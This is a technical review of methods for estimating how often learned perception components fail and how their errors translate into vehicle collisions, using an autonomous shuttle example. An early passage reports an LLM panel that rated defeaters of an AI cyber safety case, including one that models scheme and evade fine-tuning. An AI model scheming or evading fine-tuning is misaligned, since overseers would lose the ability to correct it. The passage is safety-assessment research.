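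To validate the method, the researchers tested it on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. All had known outcomes and had appeared after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasters, even though those forecasters sometimes had over six months' more information. But the panel's probabilities were less extreme, so better calibration alone does not show that it forecast better. If 40% of the events happen, a forecaster who answers 40% every time is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. Cooke's information score is designed to penalise this.

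Barrett and colleagues then used the panel to assess eight defeaters of a safety case for the claim that an AI system could not give meaningful help to cyberattackers. Defeaters are specific reasons to doubt a claim, an argument step or a piece of evidence. The panel gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%. The eighth, that models scheme and evade fine-tuning, got 19%. Over ten repeated runs, the standard deviations were only 4 to 7 percentage points.

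The researchers present this consistency as an advantage over human panels, whose answers vary. Consistency shows that the method is repeatable, but not that its answers are right. Fifty instances of one model have the same training and can make the same mistakes, whatever roles they are assigned. The weighting makes this worse because it gives more influence to an instance that repeats a wrong answer in every round. There are also no recorded outcomes for the defeaters to check the answers against, and success on general forecasting questions is weak evidence of accuracy on safety claims. Barrett and colleagues themselves recommend combining models with human experts.

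A later study, *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026), applied Cooke-style weights to panels of language models, based on their performance on seed questions rather than their consistency. These weights gave the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, though not the best result on every measure, and their advantage was clearer when some of the models were unreliable. Performance on seed questions is a better basis for weighting, but the study tested it on questions with known answers, not claims from safety cases. Testing models on safety claims would require claims that were settled after the models' training ended. The Shuttle estimates would be unsuitable because the training data already include what happened.

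## How often a learned component errs in use

Earlier calculations assumed a failure probability for the shuttle's detector, such as one in 1,000 demands. Developers usually have a benchmark score instead, which measures how well the detector's outputs match the labels on a fixed set of test images. An assessor cannot use that score as a failure probability, because the test images differ from those on the route, some labels are wrong, and many errors are harmless.

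### What a benchmark score leaves out

Conditions on the road can be much harder than those in the test images. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime scenes and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Average precision, a score that is higher when a detector finds more objects and lower when it raises more false alarms, fell by up to 62.9% at night. No training set covers every condition, though training on night scenes would presumably reduce this drop.

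*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) points out that average precision also combines results from all confidence thresholds, while a vehicle has to use one. The detector gives each object it reports a confidence score, and the vehicle ignores reports below the threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces missed pedestrians but increases false alarms, so the same detector can have different miss rates at different thresholds.

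Label errors also distort the score. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled four widely used image sets, with at least 11 people classifying each object. Relabelling increased the number of labelled objects in KITTI, a set of street scenes, by 60%. Under the new labels, one detector's score on KITTI fell from 74.7 to 26.7 out of 100, while its score on another set of street scenes rose from 38.1 to 44.4.

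Most of the objects missing from KITTI's labels are small, partly hidden or in areas that the original labellers chose to ignore. Among clearly identifiable objects at least 40 pixels high, the missing labels equal 2.4% of the original total. But *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) reports that the rate of missing or inaccurate labels for KITTI's pedestrians is at least 18%. Even 2.4% is far too high for measuring a miss rate of one in 10,000, because nearly every disagreement between such a good detector and the labels would come from a wrong label.

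Many perception errors do not matter for safety. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) estimated how hard a vehicle would have to brake because of each missed object, and how much speed it would lose to each false alarm. Between 65% and 93% of errors fell below the paper's thresholds for concern. One system missed 3,865 cars in a standard data set, and 919 of these misses would have required braking of at least 4 m/s². The figure of 919 is an upper bound, since about 90% of such misses involved cars outside the vehicle's path. However, according to *EPSM* (2025), systems that do well on conventional measures can still make errors that lead to severe accidents.

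### Dividing the inputs into cells

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, proposed a way to estimate the error rate in actual use. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extended it to robots. The model divides all possible inputs into m small cells and, like Popov's model of driving conditions, weights each by its share of actual use. If cell i has share wᵢ, and the network misclassifies a random input from it with probability λᵢ, the overall error probability per input is

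λ = w₁λ₁ + w₂λ₂ + … + wₘλₘ.

The cells must be small enough that all inputs in a cell have the same correct answer. To choose the size, the researchers find the smallest distance between any two inputs with different labels in their data. They then generate random variations within each cell and count how many the network gets wrong. One labelled image therefore provides the correct answer for thousands of tests.

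Cells without labelled images have no known answer, so the researchers take a majority vote of the network's own answers. If a cell contains images with conflicting labels, they assume the network is always wrong there.

Suppose that a network only has to say whether an image contains a pedestrian, and that there are just three cells. The ranges in the table are standard errors, and the engineers test 10,000 random variations in each of the first two cells:

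| Cell | Share of use | Errors found | Error probability | Contribution to λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels agree | 95% ± 1% | 20 | 0.002 | 0.00190 |
| No labels | 4.9% ± 1% | 500 | 0.05 | 0.00245 |
| Labels conflict | 0.1% ± 0.05% | not tested | 1 (assumed) | 0.00100 |
| All | 100% | | | 0.00535 |

The network errs on about one input in 190. To find the uncertainty, the model adds up the variances of the products:

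Var(λ) = Σ [λᵢ² · Var(wᵢ) + wᵢ² · Var(λᵢ) + Var(wᵢ) · Var(λᵢ)].

The standard error here is about 0.0008, so the 95% upper limit is 0.0067, or about one in 150. The formula assumes that all the estimates are independent, which Dong and colleagues admit is hard to justify. The shares cannot be independent because they add up to 100%, and one flaw in the network may affect many cells.

The cell without labels is a bigger problem. The network answered "no pedestrian" for 9,500 of the 10,000 variations there, so the voting rule treated that answer as correct. If the cell really shows a pedestrian, the network is wrong 95% of the time and λ is 0.049, more than seven times the upper limit. The voting rule therefore fails where the network is wrong most often. Dong and colleagues recognise this and suggest paying people to label such regions. An assessor who assumes the worst for the unlabelled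 cell gets an error rate of about one in 19.

### Too many cells

Zhao and colleagues could check all 62,500 cells in a test problem with two-dimensional inputs. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values. Splitting each value into just two ranges gives so many cells that their count has more than 59,000 digits, and almost none of them will ever contain a labelled image.

One way around this is to test only the most frequently used cells, until they cover perhaps 99% of use, and to assume that the component always errs in the rest. The untested 1% then adds 0.01 to the estimate, so the method cannot support a claim stronger than one error in 100. For a claim of one in 10,000, the tested cells would have to cover at least 99.99% of use.

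Dong and colleagues instead compress each image to a few numbers (eight for an underwater robot) and estimate the operational profile from those. They test a random sample of cells around images they have collected and weight the results by the profile. This gives little information about inputs unlike the collected ones. The weighting also counts common inputs twice if the collected images already appear in proportion to actual use. For example, if two cells account for 90% and 10% of use, the rarer one would get about 1% of the weight.

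Zhao and colleagues estimated an error rate of 3.7% for a network that recognises handwritten digits, compared with 2.4% on the test set. They estimated 23.4% for a network that classifies small photographs, compared with 8.5% on the test set. The higher figures come from the random variations, which the researchers assumed to be spread evenly within each cell. Fog and glare change an image in other ways, so neither estimate is reliable for a camera outdoors.

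### The network's own uncertainty

A network can also output a confidence for each answer. A classifier does this by converting its raw scores into numbers that add up to 1 and look like probabilities. These numbers are calibrated if events with a forecast probability p happen in about a fraction p of cases (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025, *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*). To measure calibration, analysts group answers by confidence and average the gap between the confidence and the share of correct answers, which gives the expected calibration error.

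Networks are often overconfident. The simplest correction, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by a constant that developers fit to held-out data. If a network is choosing between two answers whose raw scores differ by 4, it is 98% confident, and dividing the scores by 2 reduces that to 88%. The answer stays the same. An ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained networks and becomes less confident when they disagree. Bayesian methods treat the network's internal weights as uncertain. Monte Carlo dropout approximates this by running one network many times with different random parts switched off each time.

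Calibration measured on clear days does not show how well a network is calibrated in fog. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that, for networks classifying satellite images under heavy cloud, temperature scaling left the expected calibration error almost unchanged (0.400 before, 0.403 after). Ensembles helped only partly. Using a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model, as the network's final stage roughly halved the overconfidence. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that correcting a network's calibration can even make it worse under severe changes.

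The evidence that ensembles are well calibrated is mixed. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) cites a large 2019 study in which ensembles stayed calibrated under changed conditions. But *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) cites other studies in which ensembles were not necessarily better calibrated than their individual members.

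Developers can also add a check for unfamiliar inputs. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, did this for an aircraft that uses a camera to follow a runway's centreline. Their model does not rely on flagged images to locate the aircraft. However, unfamiliar inputs do not always cause failures. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, varied the physics of a simulated pole-balancing task. In many settings the network kept the pole upright even though its movements were very unlike those in training.

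Even perfectly calibrated confidence scores would not reveal every error, because a detector scores only the objects it reports and so gives no score to a pedestrian it misses.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction bases its error bounds on held-out cases rather than on the network's stated confidence. Suppose a network estimates the shuttle's distance from a pedestrian. The developers keep 99 cases with known distances out of training. For each case they calculate a calibration score, here the number of metres by which the network overestimated the distance. They take the 95th smallest score, say 1.8 metres. If the network then estimates 12 metres, the method gives a lower bound of 10.2 metres.

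This bound is wrong at most 5% of the time if the new case is exchangeable with the 99 others, meaning that every order of the 100 cases is equally probable. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and only the top five places are above the limit. Nothing else about the network or its errors matters. In general, with n calibration cases and an allowed error rate α, the limit is the k-th smallest score, where

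k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up,

and the guarantee is

P(the bound contains the true answer) ≥ 1 − α.

Independent cases from the same conditions are exchangeable. Calibration cases from summer and new cases from winter generally are not.

The number of calibration cases limits how small α can be. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, give the method as a rule that keeps every possible answer for which

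(1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1) > α.

The left side is never less than 1/(n + 1), so if α is smaller than that, the rule keeps every answer. With 99 cases and an allowed error rate of 0.1%, the method can only report that the pedestrian might be at any distance. An allowed error rate of one in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 cases.

The 9,999 calibration cases are only about a third of the 30,000 failure-free demands needed to support the same rate with 95% confidence, because the conformal guarantee is weaker. It limits the average error rate across the calibration sets that the developers might have collected. If they use the largest of the 9,999 scores as the limit, there is a 37% chance that the true error rate for their particular set is above one in 10,000. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 30,000 cases, as in ordinary testing.

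### Good average coverage, poor coverage in fog

Like a crash rate, the guarantee is an average over all cases, so it can hold even when the bound fails often in one dangerous condition. If 5% of cases are foggy, a bound that fails in 24% of foggy cases and 4% of the rest still meets an overall limit of 5%.

Taylor and colleagues measured this effect with conformal risk control, a related method that limits the average share of objects missed. It chooses the highest confidence threshold τ for which

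(n / (n + 1)) · R(τ) + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where R(τ) is the average share missed in the n calibration images. The last term allows for the possibility that the detector misses everything in the next image, so this method also needs α to be at least 1/(n + 1).

The detector was allowed to miss up to 20% of objects, a very lenient limit for safety. With a single threshold for fog, rain, snow and sand, it missed 25.1% in fog. Separate thresholds kept the share below 20% in all four conditions, with between 1.6 and 6.2 false alarms per image. In a second data set, the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects at night when its threshold was calibrated on clear days. Separate night thresholds met the limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, which would make the shuttle almost undriveable.

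Calibrating separately for each condition also requires more data. A bound of one in 10,000 in each of ten conditions takes about 100,000 cases in total. The vehicle must recognise the condition it is in, and Taylor and colleagues' camera-based weather estimators could not reliably identify fog. Even when fog is identified correctly, the guarantee holds only on average across all fog, from thin haze to fog that completely hides a pedestrian.

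### Bounds that adapt to changed conditions

If developers know how conditions have changed, they can reweight the calibration cases. For example, if fog becomes five times as common relative to clear weather, each foggy case counts five times as much as a clear one. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) explains that reweighting preserves the guarantee only if the weights are right and the relationship between inputs and correct answers has not changed. For gradual drift, developers can give recent cases more weight, but then coverage is approximate and the possible shortfall depends on the size of the drift.

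Developers sometimes have new images without labels. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) use the network's own answers as provisional labels. They prove that coverage stays above a minimum if the change in the data is within a known limit, and their method compensates for the change by keeping more possible answers. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) compared conformal, Bayesian and ensemble methods on seven data sets and found that, under the largest change, no method that answered every case kept its intended coverage.

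Adaptive conformal prediction, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, makes no assumption about how conditions change. Lin and colleagues use it to warn of collisions involving small racing cars. The method starts with an error level δ₁ and adjusts it after every prediction:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ).

Here δ is the target error rate, γ is a step size, and eₜ is 1 if the last bound was wrong and 0 if it was right. An error lowers δₜ, which makes the next bound wider. After T predictions, the share of wrong bounds differs from the target by at most

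(max(δ₁, 1 − δ₁) + γ) / (γT).

With a target error rate and starting level of 5% and a step size of 0.01, the error rate over T predictions can differ from the target by at most 96/T. It could still be as high as 14.6% after 1,000 predictions, but must be below 6% after 10,000. Guaranteeing an error rate within 0.01 percentage points of the target takes about a million predictions.

This guarantee holds in any weather, but only for the average over time. It gives no probability that the next bound is right. Very wide bounds can restore the average after a run of errors in fog, but the shuttle may already have hit someone during that run.

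Holding the average error rate too close to the target also makes the bounds worse. Even an ideal method with a 5% error rate would make 500 errors in 10,000 predictions, give or take about 22, so forcing the count closer to 500 means deliberately making some bounds too wide or too narrow. Suppose the average over T predictions may differ from the target by at most a constant times T^(−β). Gui and colleagues prove that a method can satisfy this in any conditions and still perform about as well as ordinary conformal prediction in stable conditions when β is at most ½, but not when it is larger. The simplest adaptive method, which uses a constant step size, corresponds to β = 1 and so exceeds this limit.

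Other recent methods react faster. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) describes one that checks blocks of predictions for unusual error rates and discards outdated limits. *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift* (2025) presents another that also revises past predictions, which made its intervals up to about 30% narrower.

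All these methods that learn from their errors need the correct answer after each prediction. A vehicle can check a collision forecast within seconds, but it may never receive evidence that it missed a pedestrian. Lin and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that their monitor is given the position of every obstacle, so their guarantee does not cover obstacles that a detector misses.

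## From component errors to system failures

Missing a pedestrian in one camera image rarely causes a crash, because the detector can still find the person in the next image a fraction of a second later. Missing the same person repeatedly is more dangerous. If a detector misses pedestrians in 1% of images and the misses are independent, it almost never misses ten in a row, since the probability is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. But if the 1% comes from a few people whom it cannot detect at all, perhaps because they wear dark clothes at night, it misses ten in a row nearly 1% of the time. A test on separate images gives the same score in both cases.

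At 5 metres per second, the shuttle has a stopping distance of 7.5 metres. If its camera takes ten images a second, ten misses in a row add another 5 metres.

### How long misses last

Most detectors fall between these extremes. A simple model gives the detector two states, seeing an object and missing it, with a fixed probability of switching at each frame. This is a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its current one. If the detector misses a share m of all frames, and the probability of another miss after a miss is r, it misses k given frames in a row with probability

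m · rᵏ⁻¹.

With m at 1% and k at ten, the results are:

| Chance that another miss follows a miss | Average length of a gap | Probability of missing ten in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent misses) | 1 frame | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 50% | 2 frames | 1 in 51,000 |
| 90% | 10 frames | 1 in 258 |
| 99% | 100 frames | 1 in 109 |

Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested how much the length of the gaps in detection matters. They replaced the perception part of Apollo, an open-source driving program, with a Markov chain of this type and had the program follow another vehicle to a red light in a simulator. They varied the share of time the program detected the vehicle and the average length of the gaps, with at least 30 runs per setting. Once the program detected the vehicle more than about 75% of the time, collisions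 depended far more on the length of the gaps than on the detection rate.

Even a short gap in detection can delay braking after the object reappears. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports collisions in 27.3% of highway runs when the vehicle ahead disappeared from the car's perception for more than 0.4 seconds. When the vehicle reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object, and braking began 0.6 seconds late on average. A detector can also register an object in every frame but overestimate its distance. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) groups such errors with missed detections because both can make a dangerous situation look safe.

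Whether misses repeat depends on their cause. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) point out in *The missing link* that misses caused by rain can be independent from frame to frame, while those caused by a reflective surface are not. Suppose rain falls 10% of the time and makes the detector miss 5% of frames at random, and 0.5% of pedestrians wear a reflective jacket that hides them completely. Each cause then accounts for half of the overall 1% miss rate. The probability of ten misses in a row is about 10⁻¹⁴ from rain and one in 200 from the jackets. Better performance in rain could therefore halve the miss rate but leave the risk almost unchanged.

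### A collision probability from error rates

Engineers can estimate the chance of a collision by putting the detector's error rates into a probabilistic model of the whole control loop. Each state is a combination of the vehicle's speed and its distance from the obstacle. At each step, the detector either detects the obstacle or misses it, with a probability that depends on the distance. The controller then brakes or doesn't, and the vehicle moves to a new state. A model checker adds up the probabilities of all the paths that end in a collision.

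Suppose the shuttle has three chances to detect a pedestrian, at 30, 20 and 10 metres, and fails 50%, 20% and 5% of the time at those distances. It hits the pedestrian only if it fails all three times. Under the model, the probability of this is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.5%.

The three miss rates are only estimates, and treating them as exact can make the system look safer than it is. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) replaces each estimate with a range. It divides the distances into bins, counts how often the detector finds the obstacle in each one, and uses these counts to calculate a confidence interval for each bin's average detection probability.

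All the intervals have to be right at once, so the method divides the allowed error among the bins. If α is the chance of error that the assessor accepts for the whole model and there are B bins, each interval must have a confidence of

1 − α/B.

With 50 bins, each interval needs 99.9% confidence to give 95% confidence overall. The chance that at least one interval is wrong is then at most 50 × 0.1%, or 5%, even if the errors are related.

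An interval for the average is still too narrow, because the detector does better at the near end of a bin than at the far end. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore fit a smooth curve, a logistic regression, to all the data and measure how much it rises or falls within each bin. If the curve changes by δ, and the confidence interval runs from a to b, the final range is

a − δ to b + δ.

The model checker finds the lowest and highest collision probabilities for any detection rates within these ranges. In the shuttle example, suppose the confidence intervals allow miss rates of up to 55%, 25% and 8%, and the widening raises these limits to 65%, 33% and 12%. The highest collision probability is then 1.1% with the confidence intervals alone and 2.6% with the widening, compared with the original estimate of 0.5%.

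Narrower bins need less widening but contain fewer readings. In one test, Cleaveland and colleagues replaced the detector with a formula that gives a 50% chance of detection at 35 metres and 92% at 10 metres. Near 35 metres, a 5-metre bin needs about 12 percentage points of widening in each direction. With about 860 readings per metre over 210 metres and 95% confidence overall, sampling uncertainty adds 2.5 points, for a total of about 15. A 1-metre bin needs only 2.5 points of widening but has 6 points of sampling uncertainty, for a total of about 9. With half-metre bins, the total rises to between 10 and 11 points.

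### The braking study in CARLA

Cleaveland and colleagues also tested the method with a real neural network in the driving simulator CARLA. The network, a version of the object detector YOLO11, had to recognise a stationary red Toyota Prius. To build the model, they drove a simulated car towards the Prius 500 times at 6 metres per second and collected 181,000 detector readings. They then made 500 separate braking runs, starting 50 metres away at 20 metres per second. The car braked only while the network detected the Prius, and it crashed in 330 runs (66%, with a 95% confidence interval from 62% to 70%).

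At every bin width, the range from the full method contained this whole interval. Without the widening, the range contained it only for small bins. An earlier method that uses neither confidence intervals nor widening never produced a range that contained it. Using the logistic regression's own confidence intervals as the detection ranges failed for small bins.

The result supports the extra caution, but a system that crashes two times in three is a poor test of whether the method works for rare failures. The study also covers only one simulated obstacle.

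The guarantee depends on the assumption that the widening is at least as large as the true change in detection probability within each bin. A smooth curve can miss a sharp local drop in that probability, for example where a lamp post briefly blocks the view. Cleaveland and colleagues found that the assumption largely held in their tests and left the theory to future work.

The model also assumes that the chance of detection depends only on the current state, so a miss at 30 metres does not make a miss at 20 metres more likely. This independence assumption fails for the reflective jacket. If everyone the shuttle fails to detect at 10 metres also went undetected at 20 and 30 metres, the collision probability in the example is 5%, which is ten times the original estimate and almost twice the 2.6% limit that was meant to be cautious. With the widened miss rates, it could be as high as 12%.

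Persistent errors also affect the confidence intervals, because the formula for the intervals treats readings as independent. In CARLA, the car took about nine readings in every 5 metres of each run. If those nine were nearly always the same, the roughly 4,300 readings in a 5-metre bin would carry little more information than 500 independent ones, and the interval should be about three times as wide. The final ranges still contained the measured crash rate, so either the errors were less persistent than this or the widening made up for their effect.

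Related methods have the same difficulty. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses conformal prediction to replace the detector's single output with a set of possible states, but the probability of each set still depends only on the actual state. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) also checks whether the model's guarantees hold where the system is deployed. Its model draws a new environment at each step, although real fog lasts for many steps.

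One remedy is to include the detector's recent history in the state, so that the model can use a higher miss rate after a miss. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, add a Markov chain of missed detections to the equations for adaptive cruise control and derive a condition under which the average squared deviation from the desired motion stays bounded. This bound shows that the controller is stable but only weakly limits the chance of a collision. For example, if the average squared deviation from the intended gap is at most 1 square metre, the chance of being at least 10 metres off at a given moment is at most 1%.

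### Bounding every state the system can reach

Reachability analysis assumes the worst sequence of errors, so it does not need to model how errors follow one another. It starts from a set of possible positions and speeds and calculates every state the system could reach at each later step, given a limit on the perception error. If none of these states is unsafe, no sequence of errors within the limit can cause an accident.

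*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) obtains the limit from complete recorded runs. It divides the state space into regions, because a sensor may be accurate on a straight and poor near a corner. For each run, it records the largest error in each region. Conformal prediction then uses these maximum errors to set a limit for each region, and all of a new run's errors in that region should stay within it. Each run counts as one case, so the errors within a run can depend on each other in any way.

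The method divides the allowed error among the regions, much as Cleaveland and colleagues divide it among bins. If nine regions have equal shares of a 5% allowed error and all 1,000 runs pass through a given region, the limit for that region is the fifth-largest of the recorded maximum errors. A search algorithm chooses the boundaries and can give the regions unequal shares.

Geng and colleagues tested this in two simulations with 4,000 runs each, half reserved for checking the error limits. In Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, a network estimated the car's position from blurred images. With seven regions, the reachable sets were 21% smaller than those from the best rival method, which sets a separate error limit for each time step. The error limits held in 95.2% of the test runs, compared with 94.2% for the rival, but the calculation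 took 256 hours instead of 48.

The other simulation was of a one-tenth-scale racing car that used laser measurements to drive round a corner for five seconds. With nine regions, the analysis showed that the car stays at least 20.95 centimetres from the walls, only slightly more than the 19.99 centimetres given by the rival method. The limits held in 97.5% of test runs, more than the 95% required, which suggests that they could be tighter.

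The racing car always steers fully left or fully right, so the calculation must split into two branches whenever the perception error could change the choice. Geng and colleagues merge similar branches to limit their number. When they allowed up to 300 branches at each step, the calculation took 212.5 hours. Lowering the limit to 25 cut the time to 49.3 hours, but the guaranteed distance from the walls fell to 8.99 centimetres.

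A 95% guarantee allows the car to leave the calculated region in one run out of 20. If none of the 1,000 runs used to set the limits hit a wall, counting them would support the stronger claim that the car crashes in at most one run in about 330, with 95% confidence. The reachability calculation adds a safety margin in centimetres, and it covers errors that come in a worse order than in any recorded run. With nine regions, lowering the allowed failure rate to one in 10,000 would take about 90,000 runs. If developers change the steering, they need new runs, because the car will see the track from different positions.

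Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, address a different source of error. Their controller knows the vehicle's current state, but nobody has an exact model of how the vehicle moves. A neural network learns to predict its motion, and conformal prediction limits the prediction error over a whole run. The researchers then take N new starting states and find the share v from which every state within the limits is safe. Their theorem gives

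P(safe run) ≥ (v − √(ln(2/δ) / (2N))) · (1 − α) · (1 − δ),

where α is the allowed chance that the prediction limits fail and δ allows for luck in the choice of starting states.

The experiments used 1,000 runs to set the limits and 2,000 to verify safety, with α at 10% and δ at 5%. Even if all 2,000 starting states pass, the formula guarantees only an 83% chance of a safe run. The theorem assumes that the limits hold with 90% probability from each starting state, but ordinary conformal prediction guarantees 90% only on average across starting states. The difference matters little when every starting state passes, because adding the chances of failure, instead of multiplying the chances of success, avoids the assumption and also gives about 83%.

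Ma and colleagues used the same analysis to train controllers that are easier to verify, and tested their method on seven simulated tasks. When the task was balancing a pole on a cart, rival training methods gave no useful guarantee beyond 20 steps, while theirs gave one for at least 50. Two rival methods matched it on some drone tasks, but their drones had learned to stay almost still.

### Working out which errors are tolerable

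Engineers can also analyse the rest of the system to find which perception errors it can tolerate. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it points. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline and point within 35 degrees of the centreline's direction.

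The researchers modelled the controller and the aircraft's movement but not the network. In the simplest version, the network estimates whether the aircraft is to the left, in the centre or to the right, and whether it points left, straight ahead or right, so there are nine possible estimates. The researchers first confirmed that the aircraft stays safe if every estimate is correct. Then they allowed the estimates to be arbitrarily wrong and worked backwards from the unsafe states to find every sequence of estimates that leads to one. All other sequences form the weakest assumption about the network under which the system is safe. Any network that satisfies this assumption keeps the modelled aircraft safe, regardless of how the network works internally.

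Which errors are tolerable depends on the aircraft's position and heading. If it is in the centre and points straight ahead, any single estimate is tolerable, because the aircraft can recover from one wrong turn. If a wrong turn takes it to the right-hand side, pointing right, only three of the nine estimates are tolerable, all of which make the controller turn left. Two of these three are inaccurate, so an ordinary test would count them as errors even though they do no harm here. The other six estimates would take the aircraft off the taxiway or beyond the angle limit.

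Testers can turn these results into rules for individual images, such as "if the aircraft is on the right and points right, the estimate must be one of these three." The rules are sometimes stricter than necessary, but testers can check them on separate images instead of complete sequences. A network that satisfies every rule also satisfies the original assumption.

A safety monitor can check the assumption during operation. In the model, the aircraft's position depends only on its starting point and past commands, so the monitor can calculate it without a second sensor. A real aircraft would gradually drift from the calculated position, for example in a crosswind. With 303 possible estimates, the monitor had 301 states, compared with 92,709 for the model of the controller and aircraft. Generating the monitor took 82 seconds.

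Păsăreanu and colleagues then estimated how often the network would break the assumption, using its error rates on 11,108 images. The probability of at least one violation approaches 1 as the aircraft taxis for longer, though more slowly for a more accurate version of the network. Any fixed, nonzero chance of a violation at each step would eventually have this effect, so the rate of increase is more informative than the limit. The estimated rate again depends on treating errors as independent draws whose probabilities depend only on the aircraft's position.

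Salay and colleagues present a general template for deriving such requirements. It breaks down the probability of a crash by dangerous scenario and by the patterns of misperception that would cause a crash in each. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies the template to a stopped car ahead. A tracker, which remembers objects between frames, loses the car after the detector misses it in nine consecutive frames, and five more misses lead to a crash. The detector must therefore not miss the car 14 frames in a row.

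If misses were independent, a detector that missed 37% of frames would miss 14 given frames in a row only about once in a million times. If the misses instead come from cars the detector can't see at all, such cars must make up no more than one in a million to keep the same rate. A requirement for a sequence of frames is therefore hard to turn into a requirement for single frames. Salay and colleagues reduce the problem by separating the conditions that cause misses, so that an assessor can multiply the single-frame miss probabilities for rain but not for reflective surfaces.

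Testing may also show that a detector breaks the requirement. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes how to correct the perception output during operation to keep the system out of unsafe states.

### Comparing the guarantees

The four main studies guarantee different things, and only one gives a collision probability directly:

| Study | Guarantee | Does it allow for persistent perception errors? | Tested on |
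|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaveland and colleagues | Collision probability lies within a calculated range | No | Simulated emergency braking |
| Geng and colleagues | At least 95% of runs stay within a calculated region | Yes | Simulated Mountain Car and racing car |
| Ma and colleagues | Minimum probability of a safe run | Not applicable, because the state is known | Seven simulated control tasks |
| Păsăreanu and colleagues | Safety whenever the estimates satisfy the assumption | Yes, but not in the estimated violation rate | Mathematical model of an aircraft |

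Cleaveland and colleagues' method can produce very small probabilities from a moderate amount of data because it multiplies the chances of successive misses. This multiplication is also its main weakness if misses persist. The method is cautious in other ways; in the test with a known detection formula, 70% of the widening was still enough. Geng and colleagues' method needs far more runs to support a small failure probability, but it doesn't assume that errors are independent. Păsăreanu and colleagues' proof involves no probabilities, so someone still has to estimate how often the network will break the assumption.

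None of the four studies tested its guarantee on a physical vehicle. Such a test would need a second, more accurate measuring system to record the obstacles' actual positions. It would also have to check how long errors last, because a simulator can match a camera's overall miss rate but make each run of misses too short. For example, simulated glare might flicker from frame to frame while real glare lasts for two seconds.

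For the shuttle, the most useful data would come from complete approaches to different people in different conditions. In each approach, testers would record the longest gap in detection and whether it left enough distance to brake. The formula for failure-free tests would then apply to whole approaches, however strongly the misses within an approach are related. If the approaches are independent and sampled in proportion to actual use, 3,000 without a failure would support a limit of one failure in 1,000 demands. A million separate images could not support that limit without further evidence about how long misses last.

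## Combining prior evidence with tests by conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor who relies on tests alone needs 3,000 failure-free approaches to support a limit of one failure in 1,000 demands. For the shuttle, the assessor also has a proof of the monitor's logic, simulation results and the opinions of several experts. With Bayesian inference, the assessor can include this evidence in the prior and then update the prior with the test results. This can greatly reduce the number of tests needed, but the result is reliable only if the prior is.

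### Why the prior matters when nothing fails

Suppose the earlier evidence makes an assessor 90% sure that the shuttle fails on at most one demand in 10,000. The operator wants to claim at most one failure in 1,000 demands, and the shuttle has completed 500 demands without a failure. Bayes' rule requires a complete prior, but the assessor has not specified how the other 10% of belief is spread over higher failure probabilities.

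One assessor might spread the 10% evenly over all failure probabilities from one in 1,000 up to 1. Nearly all of it falls on systems so bad that they would have failed during the test, so the remaining doubt about the claim is only about 0.014%. Another might put the whole 10% just above one in 1,000. A system with that failure probability has a 61% chance of passing 500 demands, so passing is only weak evidence against it, and the remaining doubt is 6.6%. Both priors put the other 90% at exactly one in 10,000 and are equally consistent with what the assessor said, but the second leaves nearly 500 times as much doubt.

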